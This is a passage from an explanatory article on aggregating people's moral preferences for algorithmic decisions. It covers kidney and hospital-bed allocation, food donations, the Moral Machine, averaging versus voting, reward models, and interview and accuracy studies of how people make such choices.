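Participants in the food study could express views about particular recipients' claims, such as that a pantry in a poor area should get the bread even if the drive is longer. In the hospital study, they could express views about the overall result, such as that saving slightly fewer life-years is acceptable if old people have a better chance of getting a bed.

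The same person's answers to these two kinds of question may conflict. Suppose someone would always choose a 45-year-old patient over a 75-year-old. A model fitted to those choices will never give the older patient a bed while the younger one is waiting. If the person then saw that almost nobody over 70 had received a bed, they might reject the policy that their own choices implied. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that comparing single cases can miss such concerns, because they depend on what happens in all the other cases.

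The food study partly avoided this problem because its features included the donations each organisation had recently received. Participants could spread the food more evenly, one donation at a time, by favouring organisations that had received little. But they made the comparisons without seeing the distribution their answers would produce.

Asking people to judge policies also has drawbacks. Participants in the hospital study saw each policy's outcomes but not the decision tree behind them. Someone who thought doctors should never use a patient's age could not say so, and could even have chosen a policy that relied heavily on age because its results looked good. Participants also could not give priority to a patient with young children, because the policies used only age and waiting time. The outcomes were forecasts, so an error in the simulation could lead people to choose a policy they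 would not have wanted.

Comparing policies ensures that the options are achievable, at least in the simulation. Johnston and colleagues point out that if researchers invent combinations of outcomes, people may choose one that no policy can deliver. But the algorithm can only recommend one of the 25 random policies it started with, and someone might dislike all of them. Johnston and colleagues suggest treating the recommended policy as a starting point for further work.

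## How are many people's models combined into one decision?

The hospital study recommended a separate policy to each participant, but a hospital can follow only one. Using such models therefore requires aggregation, which means combining many people's preferences or models into one decision. The food donation study used a Borda vote among its participants' models. There is no time to collect millions of votes before a car crash, so researchers who study driving dilemmas have tried to do most of the combining in advance.

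### The Moral Machine

Edmond Awad and colleagues created the Moral Machine website to study how people think self-driving cars should behave, and published their results in *Nature* in 2018. In each dilemma, visitors choose which of two groups a car should spare. In an example shown by Noothigattu and colleagues, the choice is between the car's passengers (a woman, a male executive, an elderly man, an elderly woman and a girl) and a group of pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat. The website has 20 types of character. Some dilemmas clearly contrast the two groups, such as men against women or old against young, and others put random characters on both sides. Noothigattu and colleagues had data on 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.

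Using these answers to program cars is more controversial than using them to study people. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) reports the objection that people need context and a local setting to take part in a moral decision, and that a worldwide website removes both. It also cites a survey in which Swiss residents' preferences about self-driving cars differed from those of people in other countries. A single set of weights for the whole world would hide such differences.

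Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors may know little about the dilemmas or answer in a hurry. They expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out when they combine many models. That should work for random errors, but not for errors that most visitors share, such as misjudging how dangerous a crash is for passengers.

Three of the Moral Machine's creators co-wrote that paper, which also partly answers the wider objection. The car would consult people's preferences only after every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law had not settled the matter. Designers could add more ethical and legal principles over time, so that the preferences decided fewer cases. But in the remaining cases, the car would still take account of gender and profession unless one of the added principles ruled them out.

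### Averaging the weights

Noothigattu and colleagues learn a linear model for each of the 1.3 million people and then average the weights, feature by feature. They do this once, in advance, so in an emergency the car just scores the available options with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. Because the models are linear, an option's score under the averaged weights is exactly the mean of its scores under the individual models.

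Suppose 60 percent of people count only the passengers a car spares, and 40 percent count only the pedestrians. With passengers listed first, their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.6, 0.4). If option A spares one more passenger than option B and one fewer pedestrian, the difference between the options is (1, −1). A then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 higher, so the averaged weights favor A, as the majority does. If A instead spares one more passenger but two fewer pedestrians, the difference is (1, −2) and A scores 0.2 lower, so the averaged weights favor B, the minority's choice. In a simple vote, A would win both times by 60 to 40.

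Averaging therefore isn't the same as voting, and voting rules can also disagree with one another. In the earlier example, the pantry won the Borda vote although most of the models ranked the shelter first. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this disagreement disappears once the weights have been averaged. Their proof uses a property called swap-dominance. One option swap-dominates another if every ranking that puts it higher is at least as common as the same ranking with the two options exchanged. For example, if A swap-dominates B and 20 percent of rankings are A, C, B, then at most 20 percent can be B, C, A. In the averaged model, the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others. Any voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking will then place it first or tied for first. Most familiar rules meet both conditions.

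The theorem shows that the choice of voting rule does not matter after people's models are averaged, but it does not justify the averaging. It applies to rankings from the averaged model, in which people differ only by random noise around one set of weights. Averaging has already removed any real division of opinion, such as the one between the 60 and the 40 percent.

Averaging does have the practical advantage of consistency. Suppose half of a group's models rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. X wins a Borda vote with 6 points to Y's 5. If U and V are unavailable, Y wins by 3 points to 2, although every model still ranks X and Y in the same order as before. This can't happen with averaged weights, because each option's score doesn't depend on which other options are available.

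### How close is the average to a vote?

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged model by comparing its choices with those of a Borda vote among the individual models. They estimated the vote's outcome by repeatedly picking a person at random and drawing a ranking from that person's model. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods chose the same winner 98.2 percent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 percent when there were ten. With artificial voters and five options, agreement rose to 93.9 percent as the number of voters increased.

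In the example, the vote and the averaged model disagree when the difference is (1, −2). Under the Gaussian noise that the researchers assume, each person in the majority has an 84 percent chance of choosing A, and each person in the minority has a 2 percent chance. A therefore wins the vote with 51 percent, but the averaged model chooses B.

These figures measure how well one way of combining the models reproduces another, not how well either matches people's actual answers. With two options, a Borda vote is the same as a majority vote, so the 98.2 percent means that the averaged model went against the majority of simulated votes in fewer than 2 percent of dilemmas. Averaging can favour a minority that has more at stake, but it rarely did so on the Moral Machine data.

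### What a minority gets

Feffer and colleagues examined how often a minority wins under averaging. They imagined a population of two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same weights, and assumed that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. They looked only at comparisons on which the groups disagree.

In the example, the groups' weights are at right angles, so the groups disagree on half of all comparisons. The averaged weights, (0.6, 0.4), are 34 degrees from the majority's weights and 56 degrees from the minority's. The minority therefore wins 34 / 90, or 37 percent, of the disputes, slightly less than its 40 percent share of the population. The shortfall grows as the angle between the groups' weights increases. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

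| Comparisons on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 20 percent minority | Disputes won by a 40 percent minority |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 18% | 39% |
| 50% | 16% | 37% |
| 83% | 6% | 26% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority loses most when it disagrees most with the majority. If the two groups are complete opposites, their weights cancel out and leave only the majority's view. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real groups are not uniform, but argue that the problem persists when opinions within each group vary.

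Their calculation also gives everyone's weights the same overall size, which Noothigattu and colleagues do not do. Without this step, people who answer less consistently get smaller weights, so a minority whose members answer less consistently can lose further influence. If the 40 percent had fitted weights of (0, 0.5), the average would be (0.6, 0.2), and the minority would win only when more than three pedestrians were at stake for each passenger, up from one and a half.

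### Strategic answers

Feffer and colleagues also consider what happens if each group, instead of answering honestly, reports whatever weights will bring the average closest to its real view. To stop any group from gaining influence by reporting huge numbers, they require the squares of each group's weights to add up to 1.

In the example, the majority can report (0.745, −0.667), as if it wanted pedestrians to die. If the minority still reports (0, 1), the average weight on passengers is 0.6 × 0.745 = 0.447, and the average weight on pedestrians is 0.6 × (−0.667) + 0.4 × 1 = 0. The car then ignores pedestrians, which is what the majority wanted. The minority cannot improve the result for itself by changing its report.

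A situation like this, in which neither group can gain by changing its report alone, is a Nash equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever one exists in their model (without randomised reports), the majority wins every dispute. No equilibrium exists if the groups are similar in size and have nearly opposite preferences. For a 40 percent minority, this occurs once the groups disagree on about 77 percent of comparisons. Each group's best report then keeps changing in response to the other's.

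Visitors to the Moral Machine are unlikely to have done this, since they didn't know the average. It is more likely in a system with a few dozen participants who know each other's interests, such as the one for food donations. Those participants couldn't enter weights directly in the comparisons, but they could answer as if they held different ones. Feffer and colleagues note that replacing the average with a Borda vote doesn't necessarily remove the temptation.

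### Medians and lotteries

One alternative is to take the median of each weight. In the example, 60 percent of people put a weight of 1 on passengers and 60 percent put a weight of 0 on pedestrians, so the medians are (1, 0). Neither group can gain by lying, but the majority now wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

Another method is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's weights. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and a false one would then harm them. The 40 percent minority wins 40 percent of disputes on average. Freedman's kidney exchange works similarly, drawing new weights for each donor. Feffer and colleagues discuss random dictatorship without endorsing it. They cite economists' objections that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked, which seems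 especially inappropriate for momentous decisions. They also doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values, and want participatory systems to include debate among the people affected.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a random dictatorship doesn't require drawing a person at random. If 60 percent of people prefer A in some dilemma, following a randomly drawn person leads to A 60 percent of the time. A single logistic model that scores A 0.41 points above the alternative also chooses A 60 percent of the time. One set of weights can't match the percentages in every dilemma at once, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can give each person the same expected benefit across all the dilemmas as the random draw would, or come as close as the designer likes.

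They also explain that if the fitted weights measure how much people gain or lose, the averaged weights lead to the choices with the greatest total benefit. In the (1, −2) case, if A were chosen over B, 60 people would gain 1 point each and 40 would lose 2 points each, a net loss of 20 points. A random dictatorship would still choose A 60 percent of the time. In the worst case, this method achieves almost none of the possible benefit. For example, if 99 people each preferred A by a hundredth of a point and one person would lose 10 points from it, a random dictatorship would still choose A 99 times in 100.

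Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these methods on real choices about kidneys, food donations, driving dilemmas and chatbot responses. Such extreme cases did not arise, and the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the total benefit. People in the kidney and food data mostly disagreed about how much each feature should count, while people in the driving and chatbot data disagreed about whether some features should count for or against an option.

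On the chatbot data, some of the 2,387 people would have been worse off under either method than if every choice had been made by coin flip. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum benefit for each person and then maximising the total. The minimum reduced the average benefit, mainly because accommodating the preferences of a small number of people left others with less benefit.

The claim that averaging maximises total benefit also assumes that larger fitted weights mean stronger preferences. People's choices alone can't confirm this, because more consistent answers can also produce larger weights.

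### Overruling everyone

Some researchers skip the individual models and fit one set of weights to everyone's answers together. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies what it calls linear social choice, in which each person ranks the options by a weighted sum and the combined ranking must also come from a weighted sum. The paper proves that the standard ways of fitting the combined weights, including the Bradley-Terry model, can rank B above A even when everyone prefers A.

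Their proof can be adapted to four invented organisations waiting for a food donation. Sixty percent of people give 0.01 points for each client and 0.2 points for each day since the last donation. The other 40 percent prefer small organisations, so they subtract 0.01 points for each client and ignore the waiting time. Everyone compares all six pairs without making mistakes, and an algorithm fits one Bradley-Terry model with two weights to all the answers.

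| Organisation | Clients | Days waited | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Score in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 110 | 25.0 | −3.0 | 0.564 |
| Q | 200 | 110 | 24.0 | −2.0 | 0.479 |
| R | 100 | 10 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.114 |
| S | 90 | 11 | 3.1 | −0.9 | 0.108 |

Everyone prefers S to R, the majority because S has waited longer and the minority because it is smaller, but the fitted model ranks R higher. P and Q have waited equally long, and 60 percent of people chose the larger one, which pushes the weight on clients above zero. The other large comparisons mix size with waiting time, so they do little to distinguish their effects. The comparison between R and S does distinguish them, but R and S are so similar that changing the weights to rank S higher would improve the fit on this comparison by less than it would worsen the fit on the others.

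Averaging individual weights avoids this mistake. If S has the higher score in everyone's model, it also has the higher mean score. Here the averaged weights are 0.002 per client and 0.12 per day, which puts S ahead by 0.1 points. This is a good reason to learn a model for each person before combining them, provided there are enough answers to learn each model accurately.

The error also depends on restricting the models to weighted sums. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that if every option can have its own score and people compare all the pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options exactly as a Borda vote would, and a Borda vote never reverses a unanimous preference. Freedman and colleagues gave each patient profile its own score, so their method avoided this error.

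Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that still ranks options by weighted sums. It fills the places in the ranking one at a time. For each place, it considers the options that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most others in majority votes. This rule puts S above R. If the majority's choices form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, the rule adopts that ranking. Ge and colleagues consider this property desirable, but someone who shares Feffer and colleagues' concern for minorities would count it as a fault. In the example, the rule would rank the organisations P, Q, S, R, as the 60 percent do, and the other 40 percent would have no influence.

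The same mathematics applies to chatbots. Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and use the answers to fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Ge and colleagues' theorem applies directly if the reward model's score is a weighted sum of features computed by an existing network and only the weights are fitted. Halpern and colleagues point out that the scores can also depend on how many near-copies of a response are in the data, a problem that hardly arises with kidney patients. Developers who pool everyone's answers have therefore chosen a way to combine people's preferences, even if they regard the disagreements as noise.

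### Loosening the linear model

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a fitted model can still reverse unanimous preferences when its formula is made more flexible by adding squares and other powers of the features. Comparisons spread evenly in all directions prevent these reversals, but the model can still go against consistent majorities. Nasipuri and colleagues also found a wrong number in Ge and colleagues' proof, but correcting it doesn't affect the theorem.

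Their own approach keeps the weighted sum but lets each option have a bonus or penalty, called slack. Suppose people agree that an organisation with 200 clients should come before one with 300, and that one with 100 should come last. No single weight on size can produce this order. But if each hundred clients is worth 1 point, a bonus of 1.001 points puts the organisation with 200 clients first. The algorithm looks for the smallest total slack that respects all the unanimous preferences and as many of the majority preferences as it can. This total measures how far people's preferences are from anything a weighted sum can represent.

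The bonus belongs to one particular organisation, so a new one with 210 clients wouldn't get it. Options that nobody has compared are scored on the weights alone, so Nasipuri and colleagues developed a second version that also penalises the weights for each unanimous or majority preference they violate without the slack. On one set of real preference data, these weights violated only 16 percent fewer such preferences than standard Bradley-Terry weights.

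*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information a fair method of aggregation needs. It points out that average weights, which one comparison per person can reveal, are enough to find the option with the highest average benefit but not to take inequality into account. For example, an option worth 2 points to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 points to half the population and 1 point to the rest. Someone who dislikes inequality could subtract half the standard deviation from each average, which leaves the first option at 2 and reduces the second to 1.5. Researchers can estimate that spread by asking each person for a second comparison, or by asking for just one and recording whether the preference is strong. The Moral Machine collected enough comparisons per person to reveal, in principle, a good deal about how opinions are spread,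 but averaging the weights discards that information.

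## Do people make moral choices the way these models do?

If each model misrepresents the person it describes, combining the models can't produce a result that represents those people, however fairly a designer does it. People's choices alone often can't reveal this problem, because a linear model and a decision tree can give the same answers. Keswani and colleagues therefore asked people to explain how they decided.

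### Twenty interviews about kidneys

The researchers interviewed 20 adults in the United States online between January and July 2024. They recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interviewer explained what dialysis involves and said that patients live on it for an average of 5 to 10 years. The participant then imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys.

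Participants first named the features that should and should not count, and the interviewer then asked about any on a prepared list that they had not mentioned. Next, they made three pairwise comparisons while thinking aloud. In the first, the patients differed only in two features that the participant had called relevant, and each patient was ahead on one. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and had six features: life-years gained, dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. They came from an earlier survey in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. These pairs were hard for the interviewees too, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

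Finally, participants rated how well five descriptions fitted their own way of deciding. Three were informal: going with your gut, choosing the option you would regret least, and choosing the one that would give you the most satisfaction or pride. The fourth was using if-then statements with cutoffs, as in a decision tree, and the fifth was giving each feature a weight.

### What people did with the features

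Some choices were easy. In the second pair, one participant saw that patient A had more dependents, more years to gain and a healthier weight, and chose A without considering waiting time or working hours. Almost any model would predict that choice. People differed when the features they cared about favoured different patients.

Many participants first reduced the number of things to think about. Seven ignored or played down small differences. In the same pair, A would gain five more years of life but B had waited two years longer. One participant decided that the two-year difference was too small to matter.

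Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. Three considered only whether there were any dependents, not how many. One of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Four thought waiting time mattered only once it reached 5 to 10 years, the life expectancy the interviewer had mentioned. They might well have used a different cutoff if the interviewer had given a different figure. Other participants cared about waiting time because they thought those who had waited longest should go first, which gives every extra year some importance. So people who agree that a feature matters can still need different formulas for it.

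If the features still conflicted, eight participants based their decision on a single prominent feature, though not all on the same one. In the third pair, B would gain 20 years and A only 10, but A had a dependent and had waited longer. One participant chose B for the extra years. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose A for the longer wait.

Four participants gave the patients points instead, though not always consistently. One of the four also described comparing life-years first and considering dependents only if the life-years were close. Another used the most important feature to break ties in points. Keswani and colleagues don't assign the remaining eight participants to either method.

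For some people, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two participants said that dependents should count only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. Another chose A in the third pair because ten more years could be the difference between leaving behind a child and leaving behind a young adult. The value of those ten years depended on A having a child, which the participant had to assume because a dependent can also be an elderly parent.

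Four participants changed an opinion during the interview. One said that working hours shouldn't matter, but in the second pair began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their minds. Surveys that repeat the same questions measure such changes more directly.

### Which assumptions fail

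Each of these habits conflicts with something that the standard linear model takes for granted.

| What participants did | Assumption that fails | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Counted dependents as none or any | Each extra dependent adds the same amount | A yes-or-no feature |
| Counted waiting time only from about 5 years | Each extra year adds the same amount | A cutoff for that person |
| Ignored small differences | Every difference counts in proportion to its size | A cutoff on the difference |
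| Counted dependents only for young patients | Features contribute independently | An interaction term |
| Decided on one prominent feature | Other features can add up to outweigh it | A priority rule, or one very large weight |
| Changed their minds | Preferences stay the same | New answers after the change |

Strictly speaking, a threshold on one feature violates only linearity, although Keswani and colleagues say that thresholds violate additivity. Recoding that feature can allow a linear model to fit the threshold.

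Suppose a participant thinks that having dependents is worth four years of life, however many dependents there are. If A has one dependent, B has none and B would gain three more years than A, the participant chooses A. If A has two dependents, B has one and B would gain one more year than A, the participant chooses B. A linear model gets the first choice right only if it weights each dependent more than three years of life, and the second only if it weights each dependent less than one year. No single weight meets both conditions, so collecting more answers won't fix the problem.

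Replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature solves the problem for this participant but creates one for anybody who does care how many there are. Waiting time is even harder to model because people's cutoffs can differ. Suppose the researchers set the cutoff at 5 years and a participant's own cutoff is 8. The model will then treat waits of 4 and 6 years as different and waits of 6 and 9 years as the same, while the participant does the opposite. An algorithm can estimate a separate cutoff for each person, but it then has to learn another number from the same few answers.

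A linear model of participants who count dependents only for young patients needs an interaction term, which multiplies two features. With the original weight of 0.8, the term could be 0.8 × dependents × young, where "young" is 1 for a young patient and 0 for an older one. Two dependents would then add 1.6 points to a young patient's score and nothing to an older patient's. Six features can form 15 pairs, so a model with a term for every pair would have 21 weights instead of 6. Even that model couldn't learn this rule from the interview comparisons, because they didn't include patients' ages. It could only use life-years gained as a rough sign of youth.

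The participants who counted points seem closest to the linear model, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. But a point for being ahead on a feature is the same whether the lead is one year or twenty. One of these participants began by giving A three points in the second pair, for dependents, life-years and weight, and B two, for working hours and waiting time, then added that dependents and life-years counted for more.

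Simple counting of this kind can produce a cycle. Suppose X would gain 15 years, has 1 dependent and has waited 2 years. The figures for Y are 10, 0 and 6, and those for Z are 5, 2 and 4. X beats Y on life-years and dependents, Y beats Z on life-years and waiting time, and Z beats X on dependents and waiting time. No set of weights can reproduce all three results.

### Why trees also fall short

A decision tree can include cutoffs and make one feature matter only when another has a certain value, so it can represent much of what the participants described. Keswani and colleagues still consider existing rule-based models insufficient, partly because these models might need an infeasible number of rules to cover every situation. In a pair with six features, each feature can favour A, B or neither, which gives 729 combinations even if the sizes of the differences are ignored. A model may need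 a great many rules to represent someone who adds up points, though very few for someone who always decides on one feature.

The rules would also have to be personal. Adjusting one tree's cutoffs for each person wouldn't be enough, because people disagree about what a feature means. Some participants thought obesity mattered because it affects the outcome of surgery, and others because they held the patient responsible for it. One participant wouldn't want to count obesity if another medical condition caused it, but the descriptions of the patients didn't give its cause.

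Like a linear model, a tree has trouble with someone who changes their mind halfway through. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of model, for example by applying a person's rules first and using a weighted sum when the rules don't settle the choice. Cousins and colleagues have since built models that process each feature with learned rules before combining the results.

### Why most people chose "weights"

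When participants rated the five descriptions, most said the one about weights came closest to their own method, with if-then statements second. These ratings are weaker support for the linear model than they seem, because participants' explanations were full of thresholds and exceptions, and they could say which features mattered more but couldn't give precise weights.

The missing numbers are a weak objection. Researchers infer weights from choices because they don't expect people to know them. The thresholds and interactions are a stronger objection because they conflict with the linear model whatever the weights are.

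The wording of the descriptions may explain part of the conflict. In the weights description, a person gives each feature a priority weight and tries to "add and/or compare the weights". Someone who ranks the features and decides based on the most important one is comparing weights without adding them, and could truthfully choose this description. The alternative, "a bunch of if-then statements" strung together, sounds more laborious than what most participants did. The ratings therefore can't distinguish people who add up features from people who rank them.

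Keswani and colleagues also warn that many participants confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. This was an easy mistake to make because the interview had asked them to imagine writing rules for a hospital. A person may think a hospital should weigh everything carefully and still choose between two patients based on one feature. The researchers concluded that the ratings weren't very useful and that the reasons participants gave for particular choices revealed more.

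### Do people know how they decided?

Those reasons are self-reports too, so a defender of linear models could reply that they may not be the real causes of the choices. One participant said in an interview that waiting time counted for more in the third pair than in the second because the patients were closer in life-years. But other participants' comments on the same pairs suggest that the gap was wider in the third pair, at 10 years compared with 5 in the second.

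*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case for distrusting such reports. In one experiment it reviews, people with a fear of snakes saw pictures of snakes while listening to a steady, fake heartbeat that they believed was their own. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the heartbeat wasn't theirs, but they didn't report being any less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing its causes, so they are right only when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

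If this theory is right, the kidney interviews should be fairly reliable about which features mattered, because the features were labeled on the screen and most of them are plausible reasons for choosing a patient. What people said about how they combined the features should be less reliable. They would also probably fail to mention influences that don't seem like reasons, such as which patient they read about first.

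People can also give fluent moral reasons for an opinion they never expressed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, and the participants read them aloud and explained their ratings. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many argued coherently for it. Participants missed about a third of the reversals even when their ratings were at the extreme ends of the scale.

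Keswani and colleagues' participants had less opportunity to invent reasons afterwards, because they talked while they were deciding. The way an interviewer asks may also matter. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped the option a person had chosen for another. People had originally missed the swap 79.6 percent of the time. When an expert helped them describe their choice, they noticed it 80 percent of the time. But recognising that an option isn't the one you chose is easier than knowing why you chose it, and ordinary interviews don't include this kind of guidance.

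The most relevant test, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), compared people's reports of how they chose with models fitted to their choices. Each participant made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine features for each option. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as basing the choice on a single feature.

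People knew their weights well. The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who tried to infer someone's weights from all of that person's choices did worse, so the participants seem to have known something that their choices didn't reveal.

Participants were much less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 percent identified it correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. The ordinary weighted sum, with a graded weight for each feature, best described only 40 percent of participants.

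If moral choices are similar, then a participant in the kidney interviews who said that life-years mattered more than waiting time was probably right, but one who said they added up weights may well have been wrong. This makes the popularity of the "weights" description even weaker evidence for the linear model, and it means researchers shouldn't accept every threshold or interaction a participant describes. Morris and colleagues can't determine how reliable those descriptions are, because they used models in which features don't interact. They also caution that people may be less accurate about social choices, or less willing to admit what influenced them. For example, someone prejudiced against obese patients might talk about surgical risk instead.

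A stated reason can matter even if it didn't cause the choice. Keswani and colleagues want a model to capture the rules a person holds after careful thought, without the mistakes they make in applying them. Suppose someone sincerely believes that a second dependent should make no difference, but has often favoured larger families without noticing. A model that ignores the second dependent would describe their past choices badly but might represent their moral view better. The experiment in the park is a reason for caution here too, because its participants defended opinions opposite to those they had expressed minutes earlier.

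Researchers can test whether people follow the rules they state by asking them to make more choices. Someone who considers only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, should have no steady preference between a patient with one dependent and an otherwise identical patient with three. Keswani and colleagues had only three comparisons from each participant, too few for such tests, and they say their suggestions for better models need checking against many more answers.

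The 20 interview participants were also an unusual group. At least 13 were women, nobody who gave their age was over 53, and on average they described themselves as socially liberal. Half of them used thresholds, but that is not an estimate for the public, let alone for transplant doctors. A few clear cases are enough to show that people's accounts of their reasoning differ in more than the weights they give each factor. But the interviews can't show how often those differences would lead a linear model to predict the wrong patient. The two pairs that everyone saw were chosen because people find them difficult, and a model that misdescribes someone's reasoning may still predict most of the easier choices correctly.

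## Do linear models, trees or more flexible models predict moral choices best?

Testing how well a model predicts someone's choices takes many more answers than the interviews collected. Cousins and colleagues had hundreds of answers from each of the people who made choices about kidney patients over ten days. They used these answers to compare the standard models with a new one they designed to represent the thresholds and interactions that people had described in interviews.

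### Transform each feature, then add

The new model works in two steps. It replaces each feature of a patient with a score learned from the person's answers. Then it adds up the scores and turns the difference between the patients into a probability:

probability of A = σ(total of A's feature scores − total of B's feature scores)

Here σ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic. In a linear utility model, a feature's score is its value times a weight. In the new model, the score can follow a curve or jump at a cutoff, as long as it never switches between rising and falling as the feature increases. For example, a patient might score 0 for having no dependents, 1.0 for one and 1.1 for two, which is almost a threshold rule. The scores for one feature can also depend on the value of another, so life-years might add points only for patients without dependents.

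Cousins and colleagues derive this formula from axioms, which are conditions on how often a person chooses each option:

1. The order in which a survey lists two patients makes no difference. Someone who chooses A over B 70 percent of the time chooses B over A 30 percent of the time.
2. How often the person chooses A over B, and B over C, determines how often they choose A over C. Small changes in the first two figures never make the third one jump.
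3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some possible rival over whom the person would choose that patient with exactly that probability.
4. The effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both.
5. A weaker version of the fourth axiom makes an exception for certain features, called the context, which may alter the effects of the others.

The first three axioms give each patient a single score. Adding the fourth makes that score a sum of one part for each feature. Using the fifth instead of the fourth lets those parts depend on the context.

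### How weak are the axioms?

Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as strictly weaker than the classical ones and say that the second doesn't assume that preferences come from a single underlying utility. That is true of the second axiom on its own. Suppose someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 73 percent of the time. A single utility couldn't produce this cycle, but the axiom allows it. The axiom requires only that whenever people choose a first option over a second and the second over a third 73 percent of the time, they choose the first over the third at the same fixed rate, which could be 27 percent.

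The first three axioms are much stronger together. The paper's theorem shows that they give each patient a single score, which rules out cycles of preference. Suppose a person chooses X over Y 73 percent of the time, and Y over Z equally often. Under the logistic rule, each 73 percent chance corresponds to a lead of 1 point, so X leads Z by 2 points and the person should choose X over Z 88 percent of the time. The person actually does so 27 percent of the time. The three axioms also exclude anyone who is ever completely certain to choose one patient over another, although a very large difference in scores brings the probability close to 100 percent.

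The theorem depends on the third axiom, which no real survey can satisfy because a finite list of patients can't produce every possible probability. For a finite list, the paper proves that the first axiom alone yields a formula with a difference between two scores, but that result rules out almost nothing. If four patients get the arbitrary scores 1, 2, 4 and 8, every pair has a different gap, so a table can store any answer for each gap, including answers that form a cycle.

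The restriction to single scores matters because some people count how many features favour each patient, which can produce cycles. The general two-step idea allows features to be combined by counting, but the version that Cousins and colleagues fit does not. Its second step averages the feature scores, although they call it tallying. To a person who counts, a lead in dependents is worth one point whether it is 1 against 0, 2 against 1 or 2 against 0. With separate scores for each patient, a lead of 2 against 0 has to be worth as much as the other two combined.

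Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes violate the first axiom by making intransitive choices. They say the axioms describe how a person would ideally decide, and leave open whether a system that follows the axioms matches the person or an idealised version of them.

### Accuracy, one person at a time

The first group had 15 people, who compared patients on dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. The second had 40 people, who compared patients on elderly dependents, life-years, waiting time, working hours and obesity. Cousins and colleagues removed the survey's deliberately repeated questions, which left an average of about 383 answers per person in the first group and 330 in the second. They trained a separate model for each person on 70 percent of the answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different splits.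 The table gives the average share of correct predictions, and its last column covers invented decision-makers.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| New two-step model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

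The linear model and the new one predict real people's choices almost equally well. In the larger group, the new model leads by one percentage point, or about one answer per person, since each test used roughly 100 answers.

Trees did worst, but their inputs put them at a disadvantage. The linear model received the differences between the two patients, while the trees received each patient's features separately and had to build the comparison from them. When each patient has 0, 1 or 2 dependents, a tree can need four tests to determine whether A has more than B. The trees' low scores are therefore poor evidence about whether people follow tree-like rules. The paper's "Bradley-Terry" model, which scored only 0.78 in the larger group, calculates each patient's score with a neural network. The Bradley-Terry model with linear scores is the logistic regression in the table.

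The simulated choosers follow rules that Cousins and colleagues took from the interviews. One chooser gives a patient one point each for having the higher gain in life-years, having any dependents and waiting more than six years, then adds random noise. Another applies a strict order of priorities. A third counts the features that favour each patient. The new model predicted better than logistic regression and the neural network for every chooser except the one that counts features. Because the researchers built thresholds into these five choosers, the result shows that the model can recover such rules from 1,000 answers, but not how many real people use them.

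The linear model predicted 85 percent of the five choosers' choices, even though none of them uses a fixed weight for each unit of every feature, as the model assumes.

### Three readings of one participant

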